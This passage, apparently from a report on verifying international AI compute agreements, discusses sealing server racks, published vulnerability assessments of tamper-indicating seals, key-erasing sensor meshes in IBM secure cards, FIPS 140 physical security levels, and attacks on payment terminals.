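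In a data center, the operator would worry that the seal is a spying device. A passive seal with no electronics would be much easier to accept than one with a processor and a data port. If the design calls for electronic seals, the inspector could bring more than she needs and let the operator choose some at random to dismantle. She would want the same right to choose and dismantle any seals or readers that the operator had stored.

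### Sealing one rack

One example is an Nvidia 72-chip NVL72 rack with a trusted counter in each of its 18 compute trays. The counters are essential. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) list data center inspections among their ten methods, but expect that inspectors would need chips with activity logs to detect an unauthorized training run.

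The inspector starts by listing every way into the rack. Computer racks have removable panels so that technicians can work on them easily, which makes them poor containers by nuclear standards. A possible plan looks like this:

| Way in | What the inspector does | What she checks on her return |
|---|---|---|
| Front and rear doors | Runs the fiber loop of one electronic seal through both | Logged openings against declared repairs |
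| Side, top and bottom panels | Fixes them permanently where possible and puts passive loop seals on the rest | Seal identity, the whole length of the wire, the joints |
| Hinges and outside screws | Covers or replaces any that someone could undo with the doors shut | Marks, new parts, changed alignment |
| Cable and coolant entries | Fits close plates and lists every cable and hose | Additions, removals, wider gaps |
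| The rack as a whole | Tags the frame and records its position | That it is the same rack in the same place |

An electronic seal suits the doors because technicians will need to open them for repairs. If one long fiber ran through a whole row of racks, the log would record that someone had opened a rack but not which one.

For each rack, the inspector should keep the seal numbers and reference images, photographs of the route of every wire and of each outer surface, and the serial numbers of all trays. She also needs the counter readings at the time of sealing and the names of everyone present. The operator gets a copy of the list, but not of the reference images, which would help a forger. Before opening the doors for any later repair, the operator declares the repair in an electronic mailbox, with the reason and the parts involved. It keeps the removed parts for an agreed time in case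 the inspector wants to see them.

A camera covers the doors. If removing a tray takes at least five minutes, pictures taken every two minutes will show the removal at least twice. The IAEA's 2011 cameras could store 150,000 images on a two-gigabyte card, enough for about 208 days at that rate.

On the return visit, the inspector examines the panels and entries first, then the wires and fibers, then the identity of each seal. Next she compares the openings recorded in the seal's log with the repairs reported in the mailbox and the pictures from the camera. Finally, she checks the serial numbers and reads the counters. She can trust the readings only if the earlier checks found no sign of tampering.

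If all the records agree, she accepts the readings. If a technician tore a fiber and the operator reported it the same day, she can use the camera pictures to confirm that no tray left the rack, though they may not show what someone did inside it. She would probably accept the readings up to the last good check, treat the later ones as unconfirmed, and have a few trays examined before resealing the rack. An undeclared 20-minute opening is more serious. She should have all the trays examined, ask the operator for an explanation, and check neighboring racks for the same pattern.

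A site with 100,000 chips would have about 1,400 such racks. If each rack had one electronic and two passive seals, checking every seal twice a year would take about 8,300 checks, nearly a third of the number the IAEA does worldwide. Sampling would reduce the number of checks, but someone would still have to fit all 4,200 seals and replace those broken to make repairs.

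## How seals have been defeated and what makes them harder to defeat

Those checks are worth making only if the inspector can recognize a seal that someone has opened and closed again. Much of the public evidence on this comes from the Vulnerability Assessment Team that the physicist Roger Johnston led at Los Alamos National Laboratory from 1992. In a vulnerability assessment, specialists try to defeat a protective device and report how hard it was. The team counted a seal as defeated only if someone opened and reclosed it, or replaced it with a copy, without the inspector noticing. Tearing a seal off didn't count, because the inspector would see that it was missing.

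### From 79 seals to 244

In *Vulnerability assessment of passive tamper-indicating seals*, Johnston, Garcia and Grace (1995) reported that they had defeated all 79 passive seals in the first round with quick, low-tech methods. Some of these seals were in use or under consideration for nuclear security and arms control.

Johnston and Garcia (1997), in *Physical Security and Tamper-Indicating Devices*, extended the sample to 94 seals, including 28 adhesive tapes, 18 metal cables and three electronic seals. They demonstrated 132 attacks and again defeated every seal. An attack took one well-practiced person 4.3 minutes on average, and times ranged from three seconds to just over two hours. The average attack cost $56 and the most expensive $750. One person could carry the tools and supplies, which were available to the general public. Some attacks took the manual skill of an average artist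 or craftsman, but many did not.

The third report, *Efficacy of Tamper Indicating Devices* by Johnston, Garcia and Pacheco (2002), covered 289 attacks on 198 seals, with the same result. Its abstract describes the 198 seals as additional to the earlier ones, but the figure more likely includes them, because the team's later total was only 244.

Johnston's *New Research on Tamper-Indicting Seals* (2006) reports that his team had demonstrated 393 attacks on 244 seals, whose prices differed by a factor of 10,000. According to Johnston's *Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006), half of the seals had critical, high-security uses, and 46 were in use for nuclear safeguards. The team defeated all 244, and none took more than about 30 minutes to defeat.

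| Fastest attack on each of the 244 seals | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 1.4 minutes | 43 seconds |
| Tools and supplies | $78 | $5 |
| Cost of attacking another seal of the same kind | 62 cents | 9 cents |
| Time to devise the attack | 2.3 hours | 12 minutes |

The earlier average of 4.3 minutes includes every attack, while the later average of 1.4 minutes includes only the fastest attack on each seal, so the drop doesn't mean that seals got worse.

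Price was almost useless as a guide to security. The correlation between a seal's price and the time needed to defeat it was 0.10, and each extra dollar added about 0.3 seconds on average. More advanced technology helped little more, with a correlation of 0.19 in Johnston's *Vulnerability Assessments of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (2006). Johnston's explanation is that electronic seals have more parts to attack and that inspectors tend to believe the electronic reader even when the seal is visibly damaged. The result for electronic seals may be less reliable than the one for price, because only three of the first 94 seals were electronic.

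The published summaries don't name products, so an outsider cannot tell which IAEA seals were among the 46. All the tests also predate the passive seal that the IAEA demonstrated in 2022.

### How strong the evidence is

An attack counted as a success if it reliably went undetected under the inspection procedure the seal's users actually followed. If the team had no particular user in mind, it used the manufacturer's recommended procedure, and if there was none, it wrote one it considered typical.

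The evidence that the 393 attacks would go undetected varied widely. For 7% of them, or about 28, the team ran rigorous blind or double-blind tests with real users or inspectors. For another 7%, users examined attacked seals less formally and missed the tampering. For 52%, users accepted that the attack would work after a demonstration or just a briefing. The team judged the remaining 34% from its own experience because no user was available.

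That last third is the weakest part of the evidence, because the attackers judged their own results. The team was also developing rival seals, so it had an interest in the outcome. But some of the bias favored the seals. Johnston and Garcia note in *Analyzing Vulnerability Results for Tags and Tamper-Indicating Seals* that security managers often sent their best inspectors to these tests, and that the inspectors were on high alert.

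These percentages show that routine inspection can fail, but none of them measures the $d$ of the sampling formula, the chance that an inspection notices an alteration. Two smaller experiments did measure how well people spot tampering. At a conference on seals, the team asked 72 tamper-detection experts to say which food and drug packages a student had tampered with, and the experts did no better than chance. Packaging gives weaker protection than a security seal, though. In the other experiment, volunteers compared genuine impressions of clay seals, as used in the ancient world, with forged ones. They were wrong nearly a third of the time, and they judged too many genuine impressions to be forged even though they knew that forgeries were rare.

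The attack times count only the minutes spent at the container. The testers had already studied the seal and practiced, and becoming proficient often took much longer than devising the attack. This preparation is an obstacle for a burglar, but a data center operator has time for it, so the short attack times are the relevant ones. A training run on 2,048 chips, the size of DeepSeek's, would occupy 29 of the racks described earlier. If their seals were no better than the average in the table, one person could defeat one seal on every rack in a total of about 40 minutes. The seals would add very little to the labor of altering a large fleet.

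The team also used only simple attacks, because it never found a seal that required anything more. A state laboratory could presumably do better. But most of the tests covered a seal and its inspection, not a whole security program. An operator who can reopen a seal must still get past the camera, the parts records and the mailbox declarations. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Breaking and Entering Is Their Business* (1997) also notes that defeating a seal does not automatically defeat the program around it.

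### Five weaknesses, and a court case that had all of them

*Assessing the Vulnerability of Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, 2005) counts at least 105 types of attack on seals. Most exploit one of five assumptions.

| Weakness | Assumption that fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| A copy that passes | Nobody else can produce this seal | Random markings, compared with stored images |
| An opening that leaves no trace the inspector looks for | Opening a seal always damages it visibly | Samples of attacked seals; examination of the inside |
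| A gap around the seal | The seal controls every way in | Inspection of the whole container |
| Poor custody | Nobody has interfered with seals, readers or records | Guarded stocks and records; control of used parts |
| An untrained inspector | Somebody looks properly | Training, practice and proof that the check took place |

New Jersey's voting machines had all five weaknesses. Between 2008 and 2010 a court considered whether the machines, which kept no paper record, were constitutional. The state relied on seals to show that nobody had replaced the vote-counting software. Andrew Appel, a Princeton computer scientist, examined the seals as an expert witness and described them in *Security Seals on Voting Machines* (Appel, 2011). He studied what an attacker could have done and does not allege that anyone used these weaknesses to steal an election.

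The serial numbers on one county's voting machine seals suggested that the manufacturer restarted its numbering with every order, so the same number could appear on more than one seal. The arrangement the state used until 2008 allowed the circuit board's cover to be removed while the seal stayed in place. The machines stood unattended in schools and church basements for days around each election, including several days after poll workers had removed the seals.

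Inspection was no better. Poll workers were supposed to write down each seal's number when they removed it, but in a sample of 50 result forms, only half included a seal number. Observers watched five polling places close in November 2008, and in two of them the workers left the used seals on the floor. The three counties' instruction manuals that Appel read didn't explain what the seals were for or how to look for tampering. No county clerk refused to certify an election over missing seal numbers.

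The state responded by proposing three new sets of seals in about six months, and Appel or Johnston defeated the seals in each. The last set had six kinds of seal in nine places, which Johnston thought would make security worse, because no inspector could give each seal enough attention. He had never seen more than three seals on one item, even in nuclear safeguards. One of the new tapes was so delicate that the official demonstrating it ruined nine in a row before he got one to work. Every tape showed damage when removed, so inspectors could no longer learn much from damage.

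In February 2010 the judge ordered the state to write a protocol for using the seals and to train its inspectors. The state missed the July deadline. At the end of that month it submitted a plan to choose a training company, but no protocol.

Someone can also break a fragile seal on purpose. Appel worried that an attacker might cut seals just to cast doubt on an election. In a data center, the operator could benefit from frequent "accidents" if inspectors came to accept them as normal. Johnston and Garcia describe the same effect with burglar alarms, which police stop answering after enough false alarms. An AI agreement could counter this by limiting seal breakages per site and requiring a full examination of a random sample of the affected servers.

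### What makers and users said

An attacker doesn't need the expertise of a national laboratory specialist to defeat some seals. In court, Appel, a self-described amateur, removed and replaced all the seals in one of the state's proposed sets in under 45 minutes. The judge wrote that most of them looked unaltered to her untrained eye and a few showed minimal damage. A company that builds data centers employs people with at least comparable practical skills.

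Other users drew the opposite conclusion and asked why they should bother with seals at all. The team thought this was also a mistake, since about 60% of its attacks had simple, inexpensive countermeasures and another 27% had feasible but more expensive ones. Most of the simple ones were changes to how people install and inspect the seal, but managers rarely made them. Johnston and Garcia describe managers who asked whether there was an easy fix, were relieved to hear there was, and never applied it. Some also felt that making a change would mean admitting past negligence.

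Explaining how to detect an attack on a seal reveals that the attack exists, and Johnston says manufacturers kept quiet because they feared losing sales. His team did not publish detailed methods either, but it advised users to assume that the adversary already understands the seal. *Why seals can't secure elections* (Appel, 2011) goes further, arguing that parties and the public must be able to debate the seals' effectiveness and train their own witnesses, although Appel doubts that this is practical. A treaty would raise a similar issue, because the operator will want to know what the inspectors count as tampering. A verifier should therefore choose seals that remain useful when the operator knows how they work, and keep only each seal's reference data secret.

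### Training, comparison and hostile testing

Inspectors need to know which attacks are likely on the seal they are checking. The team recommended training them with many samples of attacked seals, followed by practice. In Computerwoche's *Gaping security flaw exposed on anti-tamper devices*, a tester named Schwettmann says that most anti-tamper devices get only a "once-over" because people trust them so much.

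Comparing a seal with a reference also helps inspectors detect tampering. Johnston found that most inspectors had no genuine seal to compare with the one they were checking. In the clay experiment, the forgeries were 7.5% to 9.5% smaller than the originals, a difference an inspector could easily miss without a side-by-side comparison. The IAEA already compares its seals with stored images. Even that would miss some attacks, since the team classified about 15% of its 289 attacks as undetectable by any forensic method it knew of.

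There is less evidence for these remedies than for the attacks. The 60% figure is the team's judgment about which countermeasures would work, and its papers report no trial in which the same inspectors caught more tampering after training. Sponsors were rarely willing to pay for rigorous tests of either attacks or countermeasures.

A buyer of seals for AI hardware could ask for such a trial. Testers would mix attacked seals with untouched ones, and inspectors would examine them under normal conditions without knowing which were which. This would measure both $d$ and the rate of false accusations, but a precise estimate would take a fair number of seals. If inspectors caught 10 of 20 attacked seals, the 95% confidence interval for $d$ would run from about 27% to 73%. If they caught 50 of 100, it would run from about 40% to 60%. The estimate would apply only to the attacks the testers had thought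 of.

Johnston wants independent people who enjoy finding faults to search for attacks, starting while the designers can still change the seal. They should first learn from junior staff how people actually use it. Johnston and Garcia say that good assessments need dozens or even hundreds of samples, but clients often supplied one and wanted it back undamaged. The assessment report should state who the testers were, any conflict of interest, what inside information they had, and the time and cost of developing and carrying out each attack. Johnston would reject a report that found no vulnerabilities and have the work done again. A single "pass" before deployment is therefore a poor contract requirement. A better one is a new assessment after every change to the seal or the inspection procedure, with a budget for fixing what the testers find.

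### Seals that hold a secret

An ordinary seal has to preserve evidence of an opening until the inspector arrives, and in the meantime the attacker can hide that evidence, erase it or replace the seal with a fresh copy. Johnston's team proposed the reverse, which it called anti-evidence. When the inspector closes the seal, the seal stores a secret that only the verifier knows, and opening it erases the secret at once. If the secret is missing or wrong when the inspector returns, someone has opened the seal. Even a perfect copy of the hardware would not help the attacker, who doesn't know what secret to put in it. The chance of guessing a two-byte secret is 1 in 65,536, and for four bytes it is about 1 in 4.3 billion.

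One prototype, the Time Trap, sits inside the container and uses less than $8 of parts. When it senses that the container has been opened, it displays the time and a code computed from that time and a secret key, then erases the key. If the inspector is the first to open the container, she sees the current time and the code she expects. If somebody opened it earlier, the key is already erased, so the intruder cannot compute the code the inspector will expect when she arrives.

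The code also guards against an inspector who reports a check she never made. If headquarters doesn't tell her the code in advance, she has to open the container to report the right one. Johnston and colleagues think anti-evidence would also largely solve the problem of seals that the host's own staff fit or remove. Their Town Crier method applies the same principle to live monitoring. Like Petrie and Aarne's proposal for accelerators, it relies on regular "all OK" messages. Town Crier's messages are short codes that an intruder can't predict.

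By 2006 the team had built nearly two dozen anti-evidence prototypes, but Johnston's articles about them report no attempts by outsiders to defeat them. He expected that every seal, presumably including his own, could be defeated. The design depends on the sensor, which has to detect every kind of entry before the intruder can read the secret or disable the erasure. A light sensor or door switch may miss someone who comes in through the side panel.

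A governed server already contains a suitable secret, its signing key. If any intrusion erased that key, closing the case perfectly afterwards would not help the operator. To detect any intrusion, the sensor would have to cover the whole surface of the enclosure, not just the lid.

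## Building a sensor mesh that erases keys

The mesh is one long conductor, folded back and forth so that it passes close to every point on the surface. If someone cuts the conductor, a circuit inside erases the keys. IBM has sold cards that work this way since 1997. They are unusually well documented because a vendor must publish a security policy for its module to get a US government certificate. IBM's policies describe when a card erases its keys, but not the spacing of the mesh or how the card measures it, so the dimensions in the following example are illustrative.

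### From the conductor to the alarm

A box-shaped module measuring 5 by 5 by 2.5 cm, for example, has a surface of 100 cm². To cover it, the designer prints a copper line that runs back and forth across a whole sheet of thin plastic. If the line and the gaps are both 0.2 mm wide, the line is about 25 meters long.

The spacing determines which holes the mesh can detect. A hole narrower than 0.2 mm may fit into a gap and touch nothing. A hole at least 0.6 mm wide (two lines and a gap) cuts at least one line completely, wherever it falls. Finer lines detect smaller holes but break more easily during manufacture, so the designer may prefer a second layer whose lines cover the gaps in the first.

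Next, the manufacturer wraps the sheet around the module and overlaps the edges to leave no open seam. The power and data cables usually come out between the overlapping layers, along a bent path that a straight probe can't follow. On a larger module, the designer can build the mesh into the circuit board and a rigid cover instead, but then has to protect the joint between them.

The manufacturer then pots the module by surrounding it with a liquid resin that hardens. The resin sticks to the lines, so anyone who chips or peels it away is likely to tear them. Ideally, any solvent that dissolves the resin also damages the lines. Potting traps heat and makes repairs practically impossible.

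Inside the mesh, a circuit sends a small current through the line and measures its resistance, which would be about 120 ohms for copper 0.018 mm thick. A cut stops the current. A short between two points lowers the resistance by bypassing the line between them. Slight damage is harder to detect. A drill that removed half the line's width over 0.3 mm would raise the resistance by about 0.001%, whereas warming the mesh by one degree Celsius raises it by about 0.4%. The designer therefore needs lines fine enough that any dangerous hole cuts one.

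Some designs instead measure capacitance, the ability of neighboring conductors to store charge. It changes when metal comes near the mesh or when someone removes the resin above it, so the alarm can go off before anyone cuts a line. But it also changes with moisture and temperature.

The circuit compares each measurement with a stored value and raises the alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold. A wire connects the circuit to the memory that holds the keys. In a fail-safe design, this wire constantly carries an "all OK" signal, and the memory loses its keys when the signal stops, so cutting the wire erases the keys just as cutting the mesh does. The measuring circuit, the wire and the memory all have to be inside the mesh.

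### The cost of a tighter threshold

The resistance of a copper mesh would rise by about a third between 0°C and 83°C, the operating range that IBM (2023) gives for its 4769 card. A fixed threshold would have to allow for that entire rise. The designer can avoid this by dividing the line into two equal halves and comparing their resistances, because the ratio stays the same if both halves warm equally.

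A temperature difference between the halves still matters, and 2.5°C shifts the ratio by about 1%. Suppose this is the largest shift an average device experiences in a year. Suppose also that the yearly maximum is normally distributed across devices, with a standard deviation of 0.25 percentage points, and that aging adds 0.1 points every year. An operator with 10,000 devices could then expect the following:

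| Threshold | Shortest bypassed stretch that raises the alarm | False alarms a year, new devices | False alarms a year, five-year-old devices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 31 cm | almost none | 0.3 |
| 2% | 25 cm | 0.3 | about 230 |
| 1.75% | 22 cm | about 14 | about 1,600 |
| 1.5% | 19 cm | about 230 | about 5,000 |

Tightening the threshold from 2% to 1.5% shortens the smallest detectable stretch by only 6 cm, but on new devices it raises false alarms from one every three years to about 230 a year. If each false alarm destroyed a $30,000 accelerator, the losses would come to nearly $7 million a year. A clean cut triggers the alarm at any of these thresholds.

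Aging has the same effect more slowly. After five years, a 2% threshold produces as many false alarms as a 1.5% threshold does on new devices. The circuit could compensate by gradually updating its stored value, but this is secure only if nobody can alter the mesh slowly enough for the change to look like aging.

Dividing the line into more sections works better than tightening the threshold. With ten sections of 2.5 meters each, a 2.5% threshold would catch a bypassed stretch of about 6 cm. Ten comparisons might cause up to ten times as many false alarms, but that would still be only about three a year among the five-year-old devices.

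### What the alarm erases

If the module stores the model only in encrypted form, the alarm only needs to erase the key, which is typically 32 bytes long. Overwriting the model itself would take much longer. A model with a trillion parameters at one byte each fills a terabyte, which would take more than three minutes to overwrite at five gigabytes per second.

IBM's security policy for its 4764 card (2007) describes such an arrangement. The card stores unencrypted secrets only in a 128-kilobyte battery-backed memory chip. That chip holds the key used to encrypt the card's flash memory, which keeps data without power. When the mesh detects an intrusion, a circuit shorts the chip's power supply to ground, while separate circuitry wipes the data buffers.

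The newer 4769 overwrites its key memory with zeros or random values in less than a millisecond. This erases the key to its file system and the private key it uses to prove it is a genuine card. Public keys survive because they are not secret. Without the erased keys, the card can't finish starting up, so it is permanently useless.

In a governed server, the same response would destroy the signing key, but model weights are harder to protect. A running model's weights are often unencrypted in the accelerator's memory, so the response would also have to clear that memory or cut its power.

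Erasing the keys takes less than a millisecond, which is much faster than most physical intrusions. If 5 mm of resin separates the mesh from the key memory, a drill advancing at 1 mm per second takes five seconds to get through. Only something moving faster than about 5 meters per second would reach the memory within a millisecond. The delay before the erasure starts may matter more. A circuit that measures the mesh ten times a second can take a tenth of a second to detect a cut, over 100 times as long as the erasure. The designer also has to ensure that an attacker cannot disable the erasing circuit during that delay.

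Cutting the power doesn't always clear a memory at once. A computer's working memory stores each bit as a small electric charge that leaks away. IBM says the 4764's working memory keeps its contents for a few milliseconds after losing power, but ordinary memory chips can retain much of theirs for seconds at room temperature, and for minutes if someone chills them far below freezing. A module that relies on power loss to clear its memory therefore has to detect the cold before anyone opens it.

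When memory holds the same data for years, the transistors in each cell wear unevenly, and an attacker may be able to recover the data from this wear even after an erasure. To prevent this, the 4764 regularly inverts the bits in its key memory so that no cell holds the same value for long.

### Temperature, voltage and radiation sensors

An attacker might try to disable the erasure without touching the mesh, so the cards also monitor their surroundings. The 4769 has two responses. In what IBM calls a soft tamper, the card stops working until conditions return to normal but keeps its secrets. In a hard tamper, it erases its secrets and never works again.

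| Condition | Card pauses | Card erases its secrets |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | below 0°C | below −38°C |
| Heat | above 83°C | above 90°C |
| Low voltage | below 4.76 V on the 5 V supply | below 2.4 V on the battery |
| High voltage | above 5.89 V on the 5 V supply | above 6.28 V on the 5 V supply |

The mild response makes false alarms less harmful, since a card whose fan fails will usually pause before it gets hot enough to erase anything. But the two heat limits are only 7°C apart, and the gap can shrink to 3°C if both sensors err by the full 2°C that IBM allows. On the cold side, a sensor that errs by the permitted 3°C would trigger the erasure at −35°C, so a shipment left outdoors in a Siberian winter could lose its keys without any attacker.

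The 4769 also erases its secrets if its temperature changes too quickly, which makes sudden chilling harder to exploit. Testers checked the module's hardness at −42°C and 93°C, just beyond the temperatures that trigger erasure. An attacker who tried to soften the resin with heat would therefore probably trigger erasure first.

Abnormal voltages can make a processor skip instructions or misread data, and radiation can damage the erasing circuit or fix a memory's contents in place. The 4764's policy lists radiation among the attacks the card detects, but the 4769's policy no longer lists it among the causes of hard tamper.

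### Why the mesh needs a battery

A thief or a bribed courier may find it easiest to attack a card while it sits unplugged in a warehouse or a van. IBM describes the 4764 as protected "from the moment it leaves the factory vault", so its sensors need their own power.

Suppose a circuit measures the mesh ten times a second, and each measurement draws one milliampere for a thousandth of a second. The average draw is ten microamperes. If the key memory and clock draw another ten, a lithium cell with a capacity of 1,000 milliampere-hours lasts about 5.7 years. Measuring twice as often would halve the delay before the circuit detects a cut, but would reduce the battery life to about 3.8 years.

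If the battery of a 4769 falls below 2.4 volts, the card treats the drop as an attack and erases its secrets, presumably while it still has enough power to do so. IBM advises owners to check for the low-battery warning as often as possible and to replace the battery promptly.

A data center might keep hundreds of spare accelerators on a shelf, and if each had such a mesh, a forgotten battery change could destroy all of them. An operator who tampered with an accelerator could also blame the erasure on a flat battery. The 4769 reports what kind of event triggered the erasure, which helps to distinguish a flat battery from a cut mesh, but the report goes to a host computer that the operator controls. Enclosures that need no battery would avoid these problems, though they can't react while unpowered.

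### The IBM 4758 and its successors

IBM designed the 4758 for a problem very similar to the inspector's. In the policy for one version, IBM (2000) explains that users may need to trust a computation at a remote site, where someone with physical control could benefit from tampering with it. IBM wanted the card to keep its secrets despite "most foreseeable physical or logical attack", without trusted couriers or security officers on site. IBM also promised not to keep a database of the cards' secrets or build in a backdoor.

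The software has four layers. Layer 0 is permanent startup code, and layer 1 is startup code that IBM can update. Layer 2 is the operating system, and layer 3 is the customer's application. The card starts in layer 0 and tests each part before moving up. A separate lock chip controls access to the secrets of each layer. As the card moves up, the lock advances and can't go back without a restart, which returns the card to layer 0. A malicious application therefore can't access the secrets of the layers below.

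At the factory, each card generates its own key pair, and IBM signs a certificate confirming that the public key belongs to an untampered card. A remote user can then send the card a random number, and the card returns a signed status report that includes the number, so an old report won't pass as a new one. An intrusion would erase the private key, so a valid signature indicates that the mesh has not been triggered since the key was created. The inspector could check this from her office every day. She would have to trust IBM's factory and assume that nobody had extracted the key without triggering the erasure.

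IBM introduced the first 4758 in August 1997. In November 1998 its hardware and startup software became the first to receive Level 4 certification, the highest level of FIPS 140-1, as the scheme was then called. IBM also sold versions with weaker physical protection. The 4758 Model 23 had nearly the same erasing circuit as its Level 4 counterpart, the Model 2, but used a contact on the cover instead of a conductive mesh to trigger it. The Model 23 was intended for Level 3, and IBM claimed only that "many physical penetrations" would trigger the contact.

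The 4764 followed in 2003 and could also detect removal from its slot. Removal set a warning flag but did not erase the keys, although the owner's software could erase them in response. IBM also provided an external wire that owners could cut to destroy a card's secrets if they didn't want them to leave the site when the card went for repair. In a governed server, such a wire would let the operator destroy the signing key at will, so an agreement would have to specify what happens when a device loses its key this way.

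### The four physical security levels

FIPS 140 grades modules in several areas, including physical security. In simplified form, the physical requirements are:

| Level | What the module needs | What happens if someone drills through the side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade components | Nothing |
| 2 | An opaque cover, with seals or locks that show tampering | It may leave visible damage |
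| 3 | A hard coating or strong case; if it has a removable cover, opening it erases the keys | The drilling is difficult, but may not erase the keys |
| 4 | A sensor envelope around the whole module that erases the keys when penetrated | The keys are erased |

Level 4 also covers attacks through abnormal temperature and voltage. The current standard, FIPS 140-3, extends some of these requirements to Level 3 and requires Level 4 modules to resist deliberately induced faults.

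A module's overall level is set by its weakest area. The 4758 Model 23 was designed for Level 4 in almost every area, but its Level 3 physical security kept the overall rating at Level 3. A module rated Level 3 overall may still have Level 4 physical security, so a buyer who cares about the enclosure should check that grade separately.

### Certificates after September 2026

NIST's *Certificate #4558* (2023) rates the 4770, which IBM describes as its latest card, Level 4 overall under FIPS 140-2. The certificate had a sunset date of September 21, 2026, after which NIST moves all remaining FIPS 140-2 certificates to a historical list. *Certificate #3164* for the older 4767 and *Certificate #4079* for one version of the 4769 were already on that list.

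The cards are no weaker than before. Allison explains in *What the FIPS 140-2 sunset means for DoD contractors on Enterprise Linux* that historical modules keep running, but US federal agencies "should not include" them in new purchases. An AI agreement that required a current Level 4 certificate would exclude them too.

A Level 4 replacement certified under FIPS 140-3 is hard to find. *Cryptographic Testing*, a list of certificates from atsec, the laboratory that tested the 4770, has only two Level 4 entries between late 2022 and August 2026: IBM's 4769 and 4770, both certified under FIPS 140-2. None of the ten most recent FIPS 140-3 certificates on the list, all from November 2026, is above Level 3. Utimaco, a competing HSM maker, advertises Level 3 in *u.trust GP HSM Se-Series Achieves FIPS 140-3 Level 3 Certification*. Other laboratories test modules too, so a Level 4 module may exist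 elsewhere, and a buyer can check NIST's full list.

Demand may be part of the reason. According to SecureW2's *FIPS 140-3 Explained*, Level 3 is most commonly required for the keys of certificate authorities, the organizations that vouch for the identity of websites and devices. Few vendors would pay to meet a higher level that their customers don't ask for. A verifier could avoid depending on the certificate market by writing the Level 4 physical requirements into the agreement.

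### What the certificate leaves untested

For Level 4, an accredited laboratory checks the design against the standard and tests whether the enclosure responds to intrusions such as cutting, drilling, grinding and dissolving the resin. It also tests the response to abnormal temperatures and voltages. This is much better evidence than a vendor's claim that its product is "tamper-proof".

But the laboratory doesn't measure how long an attack would take a determined team or what it would cost. The certificate therefore gives no estimate of how likely a state is to succeed after practicing on spare cards, and it offers no protection against a backdoor in the design.

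The certificate for the 4770 marks "mitigation of other attacks" as not applicable. In FIPS 140-2, this category covers attacks such as deducing a key from a chip's power consumption, which may not require opening the enclosure. The certificate also applies only to particular hardware and firmware versions. The 4764's certificate covered the hardware and the two startup layers. A program that counted computation for an AI agreement would have run in the application layer and needed its own evaluation.

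The laboratory is not fully disinterested either. atsec tested the 4769 and prepared its public security policy, and it sells help with such documents to vendors that want a certificate. Johnston's advice to disclose testers' conflicts of interest applies here too, although the conflict doesn't mean that atsec's tests were lax.

A verifier could therefore treat Level 4 as a minimum and also commission the kind of vulnerability assessment that Johnston recommends for seals. The assessors should get the design documents and several months to attempt an attack, because a state operator could have both.

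## Where key-erasing devices have failed

Those assessors may never need to touch the mesh. In most publicly documented failures, the sensors worked as designed, but the attackers got what they wanted from a part the sensors didn't cover or through the device's own software.

### Terminals that protected the wrong secrets

Payment terminals are the cheapest common devices with tamper response. In Britain's "Chip and PIN" system, a customer inserts a bank card and types a PIN, which the terminal passes to the card's chip for checking. The shop buys the terminal from a list the banks have approved, but the customer depends on its security. Similarly, the operator of a governed server would buy it, but the verifier would rely on it.

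Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2008), in *Thinking inside the box*, studied two of the most widely used British terminals, which they had bought online for under $20 each. Visa had approved both. Under its rules it was enough if planting a PIN-stealing bug would take over ten hours, cost over $25,000 or trigger detection, or if defeating the tamper detection would cost over $25,000. The Cambridge researchers concluded that neither terminal met any of these conditions, despite their sensors:

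| Part | Ingenico i3300 | Dione Xtreme |
|---|---|---|
| Case | Switch and contacts that react to opening | One contact that reacts to opening |
| Rear | Mesh layer in the circuit board | No sensor |
| Processor and keys | Resin and a coarse mesh | Resin |
| Data line to the customer's card | Exposed | Exposed |

The terminals protected the banks' keys fairly well, but not the line to the card. That line carried the PIN and card details unencrypted, which was enough to make a magnetic-strip copy of the card and withdraw cash. With some practice, the researchers could tap the line within minutes using a paperclip or a needle, without triggering any sensor. They repeated the attack for the BBC on an Ingenico terminal in a London shop, with the consent of the shop owner and the journalist whose card they used.

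An industry insider told Drimer and colleagues that the modules of a closely related product met or exceeded best practice, but that nobody had told the designers how their module fitted into the whole system. The core specifications for the payment system ran to 726 pages, with another 2,126 pages on testing, but included no short overview of what needed protecting. Drimer and colleagues proposed a public document of a few pages listing the threats, the protected boundaries and the data that crosses each one. For a governed server, such a document would describe the path of a counter reading from the chip to the signed report.

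The researchers doubted that any cheap terminal could protect its card slot, even with more sensors. They recommended encrypting the PIN on its way to the card and changing the card data stored on the chip so that nobody could use it to make a working magnetic strip. Encryption would still have needed care, because on eight of the 15 cards they examined, an attacker who could alter messages on the line could have made the terminal send the PIN unencrypted.

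### How the certifiers replied

The researchers sent a draft to the certifiers and manufacturers in November 2007, three months before publication. Visa never acknowledged it. Ingenico did not answer their questions, and Verifone, which by then owned Dione, referred them to the certifiers. APACS, the British banks' trade association, denied that the evaluations were defective and argued that criminals had simpler methods. Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson add on their web page *PIN Entry Device (PED) vulnerabilities* that APACS refused to revoke its approval of the Ingenico terminal.

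APACS had approved that terminal after what it called a Common Criteria evaluation. Common Criteria is an international scheme for certifying the security of products, and the intelligence agency GCHQ ran the British part of it. GCHQ explained that the terminal had been "evaluated" but not "certified". An undisclosed laboratory had written a secret report, and APACS had approved the terminal on that basis, without government oversight. GCHQ objected only when someone falsely claimed that a product was "certified". A buyer who wants to confirm that a product is certified therefore has to check the scheme's official list, which contained no payment terminals in February 2008.

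Drimer and colleagues blame the incentives. Manufacturers choose and pay the laboratory, so they can pick the most lenient one, and the authorities that license laboratories appeared never to have withdrawn a license. The banks also saved perhaps $1 per card on 70 million accounts by issuing cards that could not encrypt PINs, while customers often had to bear the fraud losses. But the laboratories may have faced an impossible task, since the requirements were based on the assumption that a terminal could protect its card slot.

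The researchers proposed that the licensing authority pay outsiders $10,000 or $100,000 for each flaw they found in an evaluated product, depending on the level of the evaluation. Having to pay would give the authority a reason to discipline careless laboratories. An AI verifier could adopt the same rule for the enclosures it accepts.

### Criminal tampering and later terminals

Criminals were already tampering with payment terminals. In 2006, after a fraud that involved tampering, Shell withdrew the terminals from its British fuel stations and relied on magnetic strips for some months. Fraudsters had posed as service engineers to reach terminals. APACS called the number of compromised terminals minimal, but Drimer and colleagues knew of two criminal cases in which the defendants were accused of stealing eight-figure sums, though they do not report the verdicts.

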